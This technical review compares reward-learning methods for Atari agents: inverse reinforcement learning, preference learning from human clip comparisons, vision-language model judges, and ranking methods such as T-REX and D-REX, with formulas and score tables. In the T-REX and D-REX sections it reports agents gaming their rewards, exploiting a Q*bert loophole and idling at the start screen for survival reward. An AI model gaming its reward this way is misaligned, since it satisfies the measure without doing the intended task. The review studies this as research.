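The gap between known and learned rewards (the shortfall from 100% in the fourth column) is 5% or less in four of the six games. The agent's lead over the expert in Q\*bert is within the variation of about 2,000 points that the researchers report for each score.

The gaps are small partly because the experts were weak. In Seaquest, the expert scored 2,393, while the agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the true reward reached 12,400. IQ-Learn copied its expert almost perfectly and still played at 5% of human level. The gap would be much larger in a comparison with the strongest agents trained on the score.

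GAIL stayed near random play in the same experiments, even after a million steps. That is a short run for GAIL because it relies on policy-gradient methods, which learn slowly in Atari games even with the true reward. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained their PPO experts for 10 million steps. IQ-Learn levelled off after about 300,000 steps, so it needs much less practice than GAIL, but GAIL might have succeeded with a longer run.

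IQ-Learn's success further weakens two of the 2018 explanations. It used images of the same size, and it matched the expert in Space Invaders, where a shot that misses by a pixel earns nothing. The result fits the view that unstable training was a large part of the problem, but doesn't prove it, because Garg and colleagues also switched to Q-learning and had 20 recorded games, compared with eight for Tucker and colleagues.

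A high score also doesn't mean the agent has recovered the true reward. In Pong, the IQ-Learn agent played almost as well as its expert, but the rewards implied by the agent's values had a correlation of only 0.67 with the game's own rewards, compared with 0.99 on a simulated hopping robot. Garg and colleagues add that the recovered rewards depend on how the game responds to actions, so they can't simply be transferred to a game with different rules.

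### Fixed rewards from recordings: SQIL and YouTube

Another way to avoid an unstable reward is to use one that never changes. SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, gives a reward of 1 to every step in the expert's recordings and 0 to every step the agent takes. It puts both sets of steps in the replay buffer and runs ordinary soft Q-learning. An agent that strays from the expert's path gets no reward until it returns, so it learns to recover from mistakes as well as to copy actions.

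Once a SQIL agent plays well, its play looks like the expert's, so the same action in the same situation earns a reward of 1 in the expert's part of the buffer and 0 in the agent's. Garg and colleagues argue that this makes SQIL unstable near the end of training. In their Atari tests, IQ-Learn's normalised scores were three to seven times SQIL's, so a reward with fixed rules is not enough by itself.

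In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018), Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues derived rewards from YouTube videos of people playing Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. The videos did not record which buttons the players pressed, and their colours, sizes and frame rates differed from those of the agent's own screen. The researchers first trained a network to recognise corresponding moments in different videos, using the sound and the time between images. They then placed checkpoints along one video and rewarded the agent for reaching similar moments in the same order.

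These agents outperformed the average human in all three games, as Tucker and colleagues reported. They did not count this against their claim about inverse reinforcement learning because they classed the YouTube work as imitation. That distinction is defensible, since a list of checkpoints describes one successful route through a game rather than what the player wants in general. But the list is still a reward built from recordings of people. The 2018 claim was therefore already false when it appeared if it is read as covering every reward learned from demonstrations.

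The three games also suit the method because the hard part of each is finding a long route to the first points. A chain of checkpoints would be less useful in a game such as Space Invaders, where good play depends on reacting to enemies whose positions vary.

### How much of the 2018 claim is left?

The most recent Atari results come from Bajgar and colleagues in August 2026. Their method, QVIRL, keeps a probability distribution over Q-values and derives a distribution over rewards from it. It is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn directly from pixels. They tested it on Pong and Space Invaders, using 20 games played by a nearly optimal trained agent. AVRIL, also in the table, is an earlier Bayesian method.

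| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |

QVIRL predicted the expert's actions in new games far better than IQ-Learn did, but IQ-Learn, five years after its publication, still had the highest average score in both games. Its lead over QVIRL is small compared with the variation between runs. QVIRL's advantage is that it also estimates how uncertain the reward is.

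Cloning did almost as well in Pong, so a superhuman score there is only weak evidence that inferring a reward helps. In Space Invaders, IQ-Learn beat cloning by about 24%, which is stronger evidence that practice with an inferred reward helps. Both Space Invaders scores are well below the human reference of about 1,670.

The good results also depend on having enough recordings. In the original tests, with 20 full games, IQ-Learn scored 12,940 in Q\*bert and 3,025 in Beam Rider. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with their fragments of a single life, it scored 225 and zero. The two studies used different experts, but Zhao's scored 6,246 and 1,918, so weak demonstrators can't explain the drop. Adding a curiosity bonus in Zhao's study raised scores above the expert's, but that bonus rewards novelty and doesn't come from the recordings alone.

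Krull is an exception, with VAIL averaging 7,937 points and IQ-Learn 4,500, both above the human score of 2,666 listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. VAIL's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8,183 across ten runs, and the trained expert also scored well above human level.

The studies by Tucker, Garg, Zhao, Bajgar and their colleagues together cover 11 Atari games. Without a curiosity bonus, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation have passed the human reference in Pong, Breakout and Krull, and came within 4% of it in Q\*bert. The 2018 claim still holds for the other eight games, including Q\*bert. In several of these, such as Seaquest and Beam Rider, the trained expert was also far below human level, so the low scores partly reflect the choice of expert.

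The recordings for all 11 games came from trained agents, which had learned from the true reward, but Tucker and colleagues aimed to learn objectives from people. The YouTube agents are the most relevant success for that aim, but they cover three games that suit checkpoints unusually well. The 2018 claim still appears to hold for methods that infer a more general reward from unranked recordings of people.

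## How well do agents play when people compare clips of their play?

People who play a game too poorly to demonstrate it can often still tell which of two short clips shows better play. Christiano and colleagues used such judgements to train agents. In some games, these agents played nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, but in others they played much worse. Games with rare rewards required demonstrations as well as comparisons.

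### The loop

Four steps run side by side throughout training:

1. The agent plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (A2C for Atari) updates its policy to collect more of the learned reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this play, each 25 decisions or 1.7 seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs that nobody could judge.
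4. The program trains the reward network on the answers, and the agent continues with the updated reward.

The first 500 comparisons use clips of random play. The reward network trains on them before the agent starts learning, which makes the agent less likely to settle into a bad policy. After T steps of training, the program requests comparisons at a rate roughly proportional to 5 million/(T + 5 million), so the rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to an eleventh after 50 million. The network trains only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, because older clips no longer reflect how the agent plays.

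The judges were contractors who knew nothing about the method. They first played the game for five minutes, then judged only what happened in each clip, ignoring how many lives the agent had left. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### From comparisons to a reward

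The reward network gives a number to each step of a clip. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums over two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns these sums into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to minimise

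loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)],

where the sum covers all recorded comparisons. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

Suppose the paddle in Breakout returns the ball in the first clip and misses it in the second, and the network gives R₁ = 1.2 and R₂ = 0.4. Then P = 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69. People sometimes press the wrong key, so the training method treats one answer in ten as random and uses 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.05 ≈ 0.67 instead. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.67 ≈ 0.40. If an update then widens the difference between the sums from 0.8 to 2.0, the loss falls to 0.17. The allowance for random answers also limits the loss from any single answer to about 3, so one mistaken answer can't dominate training.

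Only the difference R₁ − R₂ affects the prediction. Adding the same number to the reward at every step doesn't change the prediction, so comparisons can't determine whether an average step should earn a positive or a negative reward. The program rescales the rewards to an average of zero. This creates no survival bias, because the agent plays one continuous game.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. They asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most.

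### Seven games with 5,500 human comparisons

The researchers tested the method on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used up to 5,500 human comparisons per game and ran separate experiments with a synthetic oracle.

Agents trained with synthetic labels played as well or nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in Beam Rider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close. They never played as well in Breakout or Space Invaders, although they often passed the first level of Space Invaders.

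The paper is inconsistent about the number of synthetic labels used for Atari. One sentence gives 350, 700 and 1,400, which are the numbers used for the simulated robots, and the next gives 3,300. The higher number is almost certainly right, because Christiano and colleagues compare the human results with results from 40% fewer synthetic labels, and 3,300 is 40% less than 5,500. Ibarz and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the earlier one, also list its Atari scores under 3,300 and 5,500 labels. Some runs probably used even more labels, because Ibarz and colleagues list a Breakout score of 20 for both numbers, while the 2017 paper mentions a score of 50 "with enough labels".

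Agents trained on human labels usually played as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to judge.

In Enduro, agents trained on human labels scored higher than agents trained on the true reward. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes another car, so an agent trained on the score had little to learn from. The judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent trained on their labels was rewarded for the steps leading up to it. This advantage depends on the learning algorithm, because DQN reached a comparable score with the true reward alone.

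The researchers also taught an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars, which the score doesn't reward. After the researchers had made about 1,300 comparisons themselves, the agent kept level for much of the game, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues replaced A2C with DQfD, the method from Hester and colleagues that trains a Q-network on recorded games before and during play. DQfD combines the usual Q-learning loss with a *margin loss* on the recorded decisions:

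max over a [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, expert's action),

where m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. If the expert moved right, and the network values "right" at 2.0 and "left" at 1.6, the loss is 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6. It disappears once the expert's action leads all others by at least 1. The recordings stay in the replay buffer permanently, while the agent's oldest experience makes way for new play.

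In this version, the reward comes from a network trained on comparisons instead of from the game's score. Christiano and colleagues had preferred policy-gradient methods because they wanted an algorithm that could cope with a changing reward. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by leaving rewards out of the buffer and recalculating them with the current reward network whenever the agent reused old experience.

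The agent first learns to imitate the recordings. It then plays, an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips, and the reward network trains on the answers. The agent trains on the recordings again, now with learned rewards, and then plays 500 rounds of 100,000 decisions, with new comparisons after each round. The full schedule has 6,800 labels, and shorter ones have 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The program chooses clips at random because choosing them by disagreement had not improved the results.

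Most experiments used the synthetic oracle. The table gives scores without demonstrations, next to the A2C scores from 2017.

| Game | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 16,926 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 30.5 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 860.5 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 14.6 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 42,055 |

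When trained on comparisons alone, the DQN agent outscored the human reference in three of the six games, and the A2C agent did so in one. In several games, changing the learning algorithm affected scores much more than changing the number of labels. With 3,400 labels, the DQN agent still scored 1,400 in Enduro. A low score after preference learning can therefore be due more to the learning algorithm than to the quality of the learned reward.

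The full experiment added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. Imitation alone did badly in most games, as Hester and colleagues had also found. Imitation followed by preference learning did better than imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. In seven of the nine games, about 1,100 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone.

Demonstrations greatly improved preference learning in the three exploration games and in Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, usually a single playthrough, brought a clear improvement. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the demonstrator played worse than the agent could learn to play on its own.

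Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The demonstrator's five games of Montezuma's Revenge contain 17,949 decisions, or about 20 minutes of play, while the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours at 750 answers an hour.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye needed demonstrations

Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in these two games. Comparisons can only rank what the agent has already done, and an untrained agent almost never scores in either game. When neither clip contains points, the oracle labels them a tie, which trains the network to value both clips equally. The agent can't learn where the first key is from even thousands of such ties. Even a perfect attempt to reach the key would take about 70 decisions, which would fill nearly three clips, and only the last clip would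 contain points.

A person could in principle do better than the oracle by favouring clips in which the agent heads towards the key. The human annotators did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but their answers created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

Demonstrations solve this problem by teaching the agent to score points from the start, so that its clips contain events worth comparing. They can also supply labels. In some runs, the program paired each of the agent's first clips with a clip from a demonstration and automatically marked the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 labels. These labels raised scores in all three exploration games. They were essential in Private Eye, where ordinary comparisons made the agent play worse than imitation alone did. The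 labels lowered the score in Breakout, where the demonstrator had never learned to send the ball behind the wall.

### Two superhuman games, or five?

Ibarz and colleagues classed the agents' play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman by comparing it with their demonstrator's. The table gives the scores with demonstrations, the full set of synthetic labels and the automatic labels. Both percentages set random play at 0%.

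| Game | Agent's score | Relative to demonstrator's average | Relative to human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 24% | 23% |
| Breakout | 85 | 229% | 289% |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 187% | 139% |
| Hero | 35,000 | 49% | 114% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 9% | 63% |
| Pong | 19 | 313% | 112% |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 72% | 75% |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 16% | 104% |
| Seaquest | 500 | 1% | 1% |

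Breakout also belongs on the list if the agent is compared with the demonstrator's average. The agent's score of 85 is higher than even the demonstrator's best, 79. The paper doesn't explain why it leaves Breakout out, but scores in that game varied widely between runs, which may be the reason. The agent was superhuman in five games by the usual human reference.

All these scores come from the synthetic oracle. With human annotators, results were similar in most games and better in Beam Rider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because the annotators made mistakes and had their own ideas of good play.

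### Choosing better questions

Few recent papers on preference learning use Atari. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for instance, compares several methods on six tasks with simulated walking bodies. Human judges are also rare. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most preference research in robotics uses an oracle because human judges cost too much.

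This is one reason to choose questions carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that most methods choose questions where the learned reward is uncertain. It also lists other criteria, such as whether a question is easy to answer and whether the clips show the agent's current behaviour. Choosing questions by uncertainty alone lowered performance in some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped this approach.

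Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, offer an explanation. A question about an uncertain reward may concern situations that a good player would never enter. Their method instead looks for disagreement about which course of play is better overall. It trains several reward networks, derives a value function V from each, and chooses the two stretches of play, A and B, that maximise

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

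Suppose V₁ gives A 10 and B 4, while V₂ gives A 6 and B 8. The result is |4 − (−4)| = 8, and the question is worth asking because the two functions rank the pair differently. If V₂ instead gave A 6 and B 0, the result would be zero because both functions would put A six points ahead. An answer could not then help to choose between the functions.

OPRIDE learns only from stored recordings, without acting in the environment. Yang and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed earlier methods on simulated movement, manipulation and navigation tasks. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it did well with as few as ten comparisons between clips.

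*Uni-RLHF* (2024) trained agents on stored play from five Atari games, using 2,000 comparisons per game from paid crowd workers. It showed the workers five expert-judged examples and discarded answers from anyone who did badly on test questions. In a separate driving task, these measures brought agreement with experts to 98%. The table shows average Atari scores over three runs of the same learning algorithm.

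| Game | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Agents trained on crowd labels outscored those trained on synthetic labels in every game, though in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that people notice details that a sum of points over a short clip leaves out. This could explain the result in Breakout, where a person can see the paddle reach the ball even if no brick breaks, but Ibarz and colleagues found human labels worse than synthetic ones in the same game. Crowd labels also worked in Q\*bert, where contractors' labels had failed in 2017. The task was easier, however, because the recordings already contained competent play,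 and the learning algorithm keeps its value estimates low for actions that the recordings lack. Some of the agents' skill may therefore have come from the recordings rather than the labels.

### What are people judging?

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people add up the reward in each clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare this *partial return* model with two alternatives. The *regret* model assumes that people look for mistakes. It measures

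regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)],

which is the value lost at each decision by not taking the best action. The third model adds up the reward in the clip and the change in the value of the situation from start to finish. It agrees with the regret model unless chance affects the outcome, in which case it also gives credit for luck.

Suppose that in one clip of Breakout, a ball hit earlier breaks a red brick while the paddle drifts too far away to hit the ball when it comes back. In another clip, the paddle moves under a falling ball but no brick breaks. The first clip's partial return is 7 points higher, but the second has lower regret because the player made no mistake. If people preferred the second clip, a reward network trained on the assumption that they compare partial returns would learn to give points for moving under the ball.

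Knox and others found earlier that regret described people's choices better than partial return did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to choose according to a given model. In a simple driving game, participants followed the model much more closely after being trained in it, but the training did not carry over to a new task. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller and less consistent effect.

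The 2017 instructions probably had a similar influence, since judges were told to count only events visible in the clip. The Enduro judges still rewarded progress towards overtaking, which fits the models that look ahead. Their answers helped because the network learned to reward that progress in itself. No known Atari experiment has compared the three models directly.

### AI models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can make the comparisons in place of a person. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) keeps the loop of Christiano and colleagues but gives the model pairs of images and a written description of the goal. The model picks the image closer to the goal, and its choices are used to train the reward network.

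No published Atari scores from this loop are known, and recent versions target other tasks. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the model judge either pairs or longer lists of images of a simulated robot arm. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) compares single images because models still reason less reliably about several images or video. Comparing single images would be a serious handicap in Breakout, where one image doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

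The nearest evidence comes from racing games. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) asked several models three questions about five-frame sequences from Trackmania and compared the models' answers with a person's. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the real events and reports few that didn't happen.

| Model | Car in the middle of the road | Car moving forward | Car hitting a barrier |
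|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 70.4 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 84.0 | 76.9 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 79.3 | 95.3 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron3-Omni | 81.1 | 93.0 | 0.4 |

The high scores for moving forward mean little, because the car moved forward about 87% of the time and a program that always answered "yes" would score 93. Collisions are a better test because they are brief and rare, as scoring events are in many Atari games, and the models' scores for collisions differ greatly. A simple formula that combined each model's three answers, fitted to human labels, raised Nemotron3-Omni's score for collisions from 0.4 to 67.4. The person who labelled the test set took less than an hour to label all four and a half minutes of play.

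Labels of this quality had little effect on an agent's behaviour. In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), the same two researchers trained an agent on recorded driving labelled by Qwen-3.5. The agent spent 43% of its time in the middle of the road when told to stay there and 37% when told to avoid it. An agent that copied the recordings, without using rewards, spent 45% of its time there.

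Judging whole performances may be easier than labelling individual moments. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) had a model choose the best of five racing agents, and the model tended to pick agents that human experts also favoured. It could use recorded driving data as well as video.

A language model can also write the reward function itself. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) gave one a short description of an Atari game and the types of object in it, but no information about the score. The model wrote functions for relations between objects, such as whether the chicken in Freeway has reached the top, and combined them into a reward. The researchers then trained PPO agents on that reward for 10 million frames. In Freeway and Seaquest, these agents were competitive with PPO agents trained on the true reward. In Pong, they improved but remained behind.

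This is the strongest Atari result here that uses an AI model in place of human judges, but the program received the exact position of every object from the OCAtari software instead of working it out from the screen. Because the reward was readable code, the researchers could see that one version had failed in Freeway because it had not identified which chicken the player controls.

Vision-language models can often identify the goal of an Atari game even when they play it badly. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o correctly named fetching the key as the goal in Montezuma's Revenge but consistently failed to get it. *AtariBench* (2026) tested newer models as players, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but agents trained by reinforcement learning on each game's score still ranked first in 14 of 16 games. A model that can name the goal but not reach it might still be useful as a judge,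 provided it can tell from a clip whether the agent is getting closer to the goal.

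## How can an agent beat its demonstrator without seeing the score?

An agent that learns only from recorded games usually plays no better than the person or program that played them. Since 2019, several methods have beaten their demonstrators on Atari without training on the score. T-REX and D-REX learn what distinguishes better play from worse. GIRIL and ILDE reward the agent for reaching situations that the recordings don't cover. Most of the demonstrators were trained agents of modest skill, and in some games an agent trained on a reward that contains no information about the game beats them too.

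### Why imitation stops at the expert's level

Suppose the expert in a set of Breakout recordings misses every tenth ball. A perfect clone misses just as many. In adversarial imitation, a classifier gives the agent less reward when its play is easy to tell apart from the expert's, so an agent that returned every ball would be rewarded less. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the recorded play close to optimal, which favours rewards under which the missed balls hardly matter. Maximum-entropy methods allow for occasional errors, but they still tie the agent's performance to the demonstrator's.

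Suppose a player breaks 5, 12 and 30 bricks in three games, and someone ranks the games from worst to best. A reward function learned from this ranking only has to give the better games a higher total, rather than make any of them look optimal. A reward for each broken brick does this, and it also gives a game with 200 broken bricks a higher total than any of the recordings. An agent trained on that reward can therefore learn to play better than the demonstrator.

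The danger is that other rewards also fit the ranking. The better games were probably longer too, so a reward for every second of play would fit equally well.

Three of the four researchers behind T-REX, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, analysed how much a ranking helps. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, and Φ is a game's feature totals, then ranking game B above game A requires

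w · (Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0.

Each comparison rules out about half of the possible reward weights, so seven comparisons chosen at random would eliminate about 99% of the wrong ones. Comparisons between a dozen games by the same improving player overlap in which weights they rule out, so they probably eliminate fewer.

Brown and colleagues also prove that the agent beats its demonstrator if

J(best policy) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e/(1 − γ),

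where J is the discounted true return, e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and d is the largest difference between the feature totals of the best policy and those of the agent. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the last term is 2 points. An agent can beat its demonstrator without meeting this condition, but the formula shows why a bad demonstrator is easier to beat. The further the demonstrator is from the best possible play, the more error the learned reward can contain.

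### How T-REX learns from a ranking

T-REX stands for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. In the main Atari experiments, it worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained a PPO agent on the true reward, saved copies of it at regular intervals early in training, and recorded 12 games of varying quality.
2. They ranked the games by score, which orders 66 pairs. The program received only the order, without the points or the button presses.
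3. For most games, the program cut out 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the clip from the higher-ranked game as the better one.
4. A reward network trained on these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in learning from clip comparisons.
5. A new PPO agent trained on the network's output for 50 million frames.

Some labels are wrong because the worse game can contain the better clip. To limit this, the clip from the better game never starts earlier in play than the clip from the worse one. This rule also favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. In Enduro, short clips produced an agent that scored no points, so the researchers used whole games and dropped most of the frames.

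*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* masks the score, the number of lives, and other clues such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest. The table gives the paper's scores, and the last column rescales T-REX's score by the usual human reference.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
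| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 18% |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 763% |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 587 | 68% |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | −3% |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | 53% |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 242% |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 2% |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 58% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. GAIL beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders, and a form of cloning that guesses the missing button presses did not beat it in any game. These figures somewhat overstate T-REX's performance, because each is the best of three training runs.

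The researchers examined the reward network by covering small patches of the screen and measuring how its output changed. In Breakout, the output was highest when many bricks were gone, and it depended mainly on the bricks that remained. In Space Invaders, the image with the highest reward showed every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations. In both games, the network extended the ranking in a sensible direction.

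It did not do so in every game. In Pong, the network learned to reward long games without a clear winner, and the agent still lost narrowly. The agent scored zero in Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. Random play earns about 1,000 points there.

### Beating a weak demonstrator is not expert play

In Beam Rider, T-REX scored two and a half times as much as its best demonstration, but only about a fifth of the 16,204 points that Ibarz and colleagues' human expert averaged. In Seaquest, it scored 1% of that expert's average. The T-REX researchers calculate that the demonstrations in Ibarz and colleagues' study were on average 38 times better than their own.

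Comparing agents with their demonstrators can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods. Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 4,100 in Beam Rider, more than T-REX, but it counts as a failure by this measure because its demonstrator scored even higher.

### The Q\*bert trick

T-REX's largest gain came in Q\*bert, where a snake called Coily chases the player around a pyramid of cubes. The agent scored 40 times as much as its best demonstration. When the researchers watched it play, they found that it had learned a repeatable way to earn points by making Coily jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed.

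The learned reward also matched the true score poorly in this game. The agent had found behaviour that scored well under both, but the network had not learned what makes a good game of Q\*bert. D-REX later scored 22,544 in the same game by exploiting what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. A high average over several games can depend heavily on Q\*bert, so the result is worth checking with that game left out.

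### Rankings and recordings from people

The researchers also replaced the score-based ranking with human judgements. Paid online workers watched pairs of videos of the same 12 games, with a short description of the goal, and chose the better performance. The researchers took the majority of six answers for each pair and dropped ties and unclear cases.

The paper's main text reports that these labels were between 63% and 88% accurate, although an appendix gives 58.6% for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed in Hero, Pong and Enduro, and its Enduro score fell from 587 to almost zero. In Beam Rider, labels that were only 63% accurate led to a score of 3,457, slightly higher than with the perfect ranking, so the order of the games apparently mattered little there.

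Another test used recordings of novice human players from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, 12 per game, ranked by their true scores.

| Game | Average human game | Best human game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
| Q\*bert | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |

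T-REX beat the best person in three games, but in Video Pinball it may have played no better than chance, because random play can earn about as much. The players in Q\*bert were also poor by the standards of the full dataset. T-REX failed in the two maze games, where the player has to balance several aims, and it had also failed in Hero.

### D-REX: making the ranking automatically

T-REX still needs someone to rank the games. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) creates its own ranking by deliberately making a cloned agent play badly. It first trains the clone to imitate ten unranked games played by a partly trained PPO agent. The clone then plays 20 games at each of five noise levels, with 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. D-REX ranks the games with less noise above those with more, then runs T-REX on the ranked games.

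The method relies on noise making play steadily worse. If the clone picks the best action with probability β, and the program replaces a share ε of its actions, the probability of a bad action is roughly

1 − β(1 − ε)

when there are many actions to choose from. For β = 0.8, this gives 20% bad actions without noise, 60% when half the actions are random and 100% when all of them are. Scores did fall almost steadily with noise in all seven Atari games tested. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex tasks. It adds that the learned reward in both T-REX and D-REX stays fixed, so it can mislead an agent that reaches situations missing from the recordings.

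D-REX also needed help from its designers. The reward network often gave a small positive reward just for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added four recordings in which the player does nothing and ranked them last.

A function keeps the network's output between 0 and 1 before PPO uses it. Since the reward is always positive, survival bias could explain the results. To test this, the researchers trained PPO with a constant reward of 1 per step and no demonstrations.

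| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven games, and an agent trained on the constant reward did so in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. In Beam Rider, that agent also outscored T-REX by a wide margin, which helps explain why inaccurate human rankings did no harm there. Beating a weak demonstrator in these three games is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned anything from the demonstrations.

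Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence. Both games continue indefinitely if the player does nothing, so rewarding survival teaches an agent nothing useful. D-REX's advantage in these two games may partly come from the added recordings of a player doing nothing, but T-REX scored 587 in Enduro and 747 in Seaquest without such recordings.

### GIRIL: rewarding what the recording does not show

*Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020) used much less data and no ranking. Its method, GIRIL, learns from a recording that stops when the player loses its first life. The recordings contain 562 to 1,875 decisions, or about 40 seconds to two minutes of play. The player was again a PPO agent trained on the true reward for 10 million steps.

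A network first learns from the recording to predict the next image from the current image and the action. It then stops learning, and a new PPO agent trains on the reward

r = λ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²,

where ŝ′ is the predicted next image, s′ is the actual one and λ sets the scale. The reward is large when the prediction is wrong, which tends to happen in situations unlike those in the recording. This is a form of curiosity, and it works almost in the opposite direction from adversarial imitation.

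| Game | Recorded life | Expert's full game | GIRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 3,202 |
| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 427 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 23,544 |
| Q\*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 42,706 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 2,022 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 993 |

GIRIL beat the expert in all six games, though only by 0.2% in Kung Fu Master. Yu and colleagues divided the reward by a running measure of its spread in every game except Seaquest, where doing so gives a score of only 732. With the same setting in every game, GIRIL would have beaten the expert in five games at most.

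The agent also trained for 50 million steps, five times as long as its expert. Some of its lead may come from the extra training, and the comparison doesn't include PPO trained on the score for as many steps.

### ILDE: a few seconds of play

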